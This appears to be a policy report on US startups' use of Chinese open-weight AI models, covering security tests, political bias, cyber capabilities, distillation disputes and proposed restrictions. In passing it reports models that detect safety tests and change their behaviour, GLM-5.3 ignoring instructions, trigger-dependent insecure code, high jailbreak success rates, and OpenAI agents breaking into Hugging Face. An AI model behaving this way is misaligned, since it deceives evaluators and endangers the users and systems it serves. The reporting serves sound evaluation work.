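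In more recent tests, the security firm Irregular found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This is a risk for anyone who gives the model access to live systems. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models recognise safety tests and change their behaviour. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure. American models also change their behaviour when they recognise tests, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it looks for either group.

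### Politically sensitive prompts

The closest thing to the imaginary coding model comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the full R1 weights directly, so that no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the answers. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, the customer for whom the code was meant, in 121 ways, including "a financial institution based in Tibet". It sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A second language model graded the code for security, and was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

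When the prompt mentioned no customer, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, and Just Security puts it at "as much as half", but it is 43%. R1 gave 250 answers to each version of the prompt (50 tasks × 5), so the Tibet version produced 68 vulnerable answers instead of about 48. This example was picked from 121 versions, so it probably overstates the typical effect. But mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

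CrowdStrike compared R1 with several other models and reports on two open-weight ones from Western companies. R1 differed from these two most sharply in its refusals. It declined 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always complied. R1's reasoning, which CrowdStrike could read, sometimes contained a full plan for the code, followed by a one-line refusal. There was no outside filter, so this behaviour must come from the weights, and R1 would behave the same way on American servers.

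CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line may have given words like "Uyghurs" negative associations, which affected its unrelated work. This is plausible but unproven. For a company whose customers include a Tibetan charity, the faulty code matters more than whether DeepSeek intended it. The company can at least scan the code for security flaws, as it should with any model's output.

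Newer models differ considerably in how secure their code is. In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese models with a prompt that described the user as working for the US government. Three of them wrote code with more security flaws for this user than for a neutral one, and Qwen3-Coder's flaws rose by roughly 130%, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. The American model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote safer code for the government user, but the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score in the test. Booz Allen added that its evidence did not show backdoors.

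Political bias in the models' text is better established. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) cites research by Pan and Xu, who found that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions more often than other models and give shorter, less accurate answers to the rest. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. TechRepublic reports that V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese.

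CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions, so its scores are not comparable with those for V3.1. Its answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Just Security writes that this alignment is deepening with every new Chinese model, but CAISI's figures for Kimi don't support that. Kimi matched the older R1-0528 in Chinese and was less censored in English. The bias matters a great deal in a search engine or a history tutor and hardly at all in a program that sorts invoices. It also affects topics other than China. Just Security notes that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states.

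Further training can change these habits, though not predictably. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers (distillation), and it often showed more extreme biases than R1. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was any evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a derivative of it that acknowledged the camps. A startup that fine-tunes a Chinese model therefore has to test the finished version, because these habits may be stronger or weaker than in the original.

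### What attackers can do with the same weights

Many of the most alarming reports about Chinese models concern people who use them to attack others. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but they also quote CAISI, which independently rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's simulations.

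Kimi K3 is less capable than the best American models at cyberattacks, but it is still useful to an attacker. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for those models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The study appeared before Moonshot had released the weights and did not test whether K3 endangers the companies that use it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro level with closed models released four to seven months earlier.

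Attackers have begun to use such tools. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American startup that switches from DeepSeek to Claude does not prevent such attacks, because attackers can still download DeepSeek's weights. The startup needs better defences against them whichever model it uses.

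Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, are partly relevant to both problems. In CAISI's 2025 tests, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. An attacker with a private copy hardly needs a jailbreak, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The result matters more to a startup that uses the model in a public chatbot, because a stranger could use the chatbot to write a phishing email at the company's expense.

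## The case that reliance on Chinese models weakens the United States

The United States could lose if a thousand startups all choose Chinese models, even though the choice may be sensible for each startup that runs its model on American servers and tests it properly. Two committees of the House of Representatives made this argument at length in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report published on 20 November 2026 on their seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor.

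The Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese AI models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks, but according to the House Homeland Security Committee, small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" the equipment. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it into a product without buyers ever learning where the model came from.

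Airbnb told the committees that one customised Qwen model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had put 25 Chinese model families to real use, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 to run each one. The committees cite Anysphere's Composer 2 as their example of a renamed model. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, so figures for spending on those developers would not reflect their use of the models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), based on roughly the first 20 of the committees' 50-page report, found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

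In a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committee chairmen recognised that Chinese models can offer good performance, lower costs and more customisation. But they object that nobody deciding whether to use these models has to account for the harm to the country.

### Low prices as Chinese policy

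The committees say Beijing wants foreign companies to become dependent on Chinese models. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees add that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help the leading developers sustain heavy losses. If so, free weights would be a temporary way to attract users, and Kimi K3's stricter licence would be a sign that this period is ending.

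State-backed investment sustains much of China's technology sector, as Chen reported in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (2026). But companies without Chinese state backing also sell at a loss to win customers. Casado himself has called it rational for AI startups to sacrifice margin for distribution while a market is forming, according to 20VC (2025). China's investment in AI infrastructure is also only about 15–20% of the American level, Rhodium Group estimates in *Examining China’s AI Financing*.

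The motive for publishing the weights is also uncertain. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, leaves open whether the open approach is a strategic preference or an adaptation to the chip shortage. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, has said that for now the company has to be open if it wants people to adopt its models, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). This commercial motive still fits the committees' account, because a company that is open only to gain acceptance may stop publishing its weights once its models are accepted.

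The committees also found a July tender in which the Chinese military required a cyber training facility to use DeepSeek. The tender is good evidence that the military values the model, but weak evidence against American companies using it, because the military could download DeepSeek's weights whether or not companies like DoorDash did.

### Casado, Midha and Sacks

Some of the people who publicised the spread of Chinese models shared this worry in 2025. According to 20VC's summary of his July interview, *a16z's Martin Casado on Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2025), Casado thought Chinese open source was the most dangerous kind because China was better at it than America. He wanted the government to fund American open-source work "like crazy", bring in the national laboratories and universities, and make it a national priority.

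That October, his then colleague Anjney Midha told a conference in Riyadh that open-source AI was "really China's game right now". He predicted a wave of American open-weight models within three to five months, according to *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’* (Nolan, 2025). Sacks welcomed open models on All-In despite his unease about Chinese leadership. He thought America was ahead in chips, data centres and closed models, and behind perhaps only in open models.

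All three men wanted better American models. None of them, in these remarks, asked startups to give up Chinese ones.

### How far the Huawei comparison holds

A downloaded model keeps working without further help from its developer, unlike a telephone network, which needs spare parts, repairs and software updates from its supplier for as long as it runs. If Moonshot closed tomorrow, a startup could keep running Kimi K3, or rent it from a host that had the weights, and get the same quality of answers as before.

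If a startup had fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 to answer customers' questions and then lost access to the next Kimi, nothing would change for some months, until competitors moved to something better or cheaper. The startup would then have to pick another family of models, repeat the fine-tuning and rewrite its prompts. It would still own its training data, which is often the hardest part to replace, but it would have to pay for the move at a time it hadn't chosen.

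A tighter licence works in much the same way. Just Security explains that Moonshot requires a separate agreement for Kimi K3 from companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million. Most startups don't sell such access, so the clause affects them through their hosts, which may raise prices or decline to offer the model. New terms for K3 do not normally change the terms on which Moonshot released K2.

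Both governments have begun to influence the supply of later models. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would let Beijing influence which models developers may publish, but it would not end open releases, because it exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The controls would not cover access through websites, apps and APIs, so a Chinese developer could withhold its best weights and still sell the model from its own servers. American startups that wanted the model would then have to send their data to China.

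Since 19 November, the American measure has required exporters to obtain a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had used such data centres abroad to get round the limits on chip sales to China. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may now slip to 2027, and the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026). A startup that counts on a new Kimi model from Moonshot twice a year therefore has as much reason to follow American policy as Chinese policy.

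Only a ban on use would stop a model that already works, and such a ban would most closely resemble the Huawei case. DoorDash told the committees that it might need six months to replace one Chinese model inside a larger system, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Six months of replacement work would seriously disrupt a young company, but it would be a far smaller task than a national programme to dismantle radio towers. The Huawei comparison works best for a product like Composer 2, because its customers might not know that they had anything to replace.

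Even if Chinese models are never removed, every startup that builds on Qwen adds tools, bug fixes and experience to Qwen's ecosystem instead of an American one. The Just Security article *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers in this way. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how many of these startups would otherwise have chosen an American open model rather than paying for Claude or GPT.

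A Chinese model has also helped an American company defend itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code. It then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, as Uren recounts.

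### Distillation and the accusations of theft

The committees also argue that American companies are paying for part of China's progress, because Chinese developers distill their models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model a very large number of prompts and uses the answers to train its own "student" model to respond similarly. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them.

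Developers routinely distill their own models, but the dispute is about secretly distilling a competitor's. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, defended "legitimate" distillation but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through a covert, large-scale operation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models and said its abilities came from original work.

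Two informed observers have questioned the claim about Fable. Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, thinks the dates make it unlikely that Fable 5 contributed to K3. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote that distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance, and his view deserves some weight because his employer would gain from a crackdown. Neither point rules out that Moonshot distilled other American models.

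The broader accusation has stronger backing. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI assessed in a joint advisory that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with their government's awareness. The House committees describe networks of fraudulent accounts that collected the models' answers. They also cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories. Those sales are separate from distillation and apparently made openly.

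Whether the accusation is true doesn't affect how well a startup's copy of Kimi works, but it may affect the supply of future models. If Chinese developers rely heavily on the outputs of American models, Anthropic and OpenAI can slow them down by detecting and blocking their accounts. Blocking will matter less if Lambert and Ball are right. *Regulate, Don't Ban* also recommends that companies take complaints about theft to the International Trade Commission, which can order infringing products out of the American market. Such an order could create a legal risk for startups by covering a model they already use.

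### Restrictions in force and restrictions proposed

In 2025, before Kimi K3 appeared, officials discussed putting Chinese AI developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have required a licence for exports to them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. They also discussed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Colleagues who feared the plans would harm innovation stopped both. K3's success revived the idea of a ban in July 2026, after some of those colleagues had left.

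Sacks, by then an outside adviser, accused "the leading closed labs" of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any such conversation with the administration about Chinese models. Anthropic opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states, as well as safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Those measures would burden some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, so its evidence deserves close examination, though that doesn't make it wrong.

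Opponents of restrictions also have commercial interests. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on 24 July Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared an open letter defending open models from about 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. The signers argued that open models let startups compete and let more researchers find security flaws, and they defended distillation as a long-standing research technique. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that want cheap AI. *Regulate, Don't Ban* reports that 179 AI companies backed an industry letter asking for continued access to open models, and that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Because OpenAI signed, Sacks's charge is harder to apply to both leading closed laboratories.

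In early December 2026 there was still no general federal ban on private companies using Chinese open-weight models. The main measures stood as follows.

| Measure | Status | Effect on a startup that runs downloaded Chinese weights |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List: Z.ai (Zhipu) | In force | Restricts exports to Z.ai; the startup can still run GLM |
| Entity List: an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six Megaspeed companies | Announced 24 November | Restricts exports to those companies; no ban on Qwen |
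| US licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November | May delay later models |
| Entity List: DeepSeek | Approved by a government panel; on hold when reported in June | None yet |
| Chinese export controls on AI | Draft; exporters must register in advance meanwhile | May limit later models |
| Ban in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure | House committees' recommendation | Would force some suppliers to replace their models |

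ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) attributes the November listings to suspected diversion of AI chips to China, which is unrelated to the use of Qwen. The administration held off on blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

Z.ai's case suggests that an Entity List designation does not cut off American access to a developer's models, although Axios' sources expected that it effectively would. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 while Z.ai was on the list, and GLM took 11% of the open-model spending in Menlo Ventures' survey. A listing may still deter cautious customers or discourage a host from signing a contract with the developer.

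A real ban would need other powers. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests the Commerce Department's authority over foreign technology in American supply chains, which the department used in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The department could also use it to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models. But the government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a ban would mainly restrict companies that obey the law.

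### Testing and disclosure

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* therefore recommends publishing test results first and basing any restriction on them, and estimates that $60 million a year would fund a robust programme at CAISI. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes requiring every capable model, American or Chinese, to pass the same safety tests before it can be sold. China could hardly object in principle, since it already requires developers to submit models for approval before offering them to the public there. Equal testing would also be easier to defend against charges of protectionism than a ban on one country's models. But it would do little to reduce dependence, since even a model that passes every test may never be followed by a newer version.

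The House committees' disclosure proposals would help more with that. The committees want a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* objects that a "Chinese" label means little without test results. That is true for judging safety, but a buyer needs only the model's name to work out what a ban or a cancelled release would affect. Such a list would have helped Cursor's customers in March. Keeping the record from the beginning would take a startup little work, much less than tracing the origins of a dozen adapted models later.

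### American open models

Nearly everyone in the dispute says they want better American open models. The committees propose a national initiative to build them, and a bill advancing in Congress in September would promote their adoption and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). American open models, if they are good enough, are the only remedy that would reduce dependence without raising startups' costs.

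By November 2026, American open models were not yet good enough to compete at the top of the market. The wave of new models that Midha predicted should have arrived by March, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super attracted many downloads. But the best American open model ranked tenth in the latest independent comparison the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

On 1 December, too late for that comparison, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model it promoted as an American alternative to Chinese models. Stratechery's *Open Source* treats it as part of Amazon's plan for its cloud business, which earns money when customers run models there. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. If that ratio applies to each attempt,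 Ergo costs about an eighth as much per passed task. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. A startup with routine work could now get a low price without the risk of a ban on Chinese models, but one that needs the strongest open model for programming would probably still choose Kimi.
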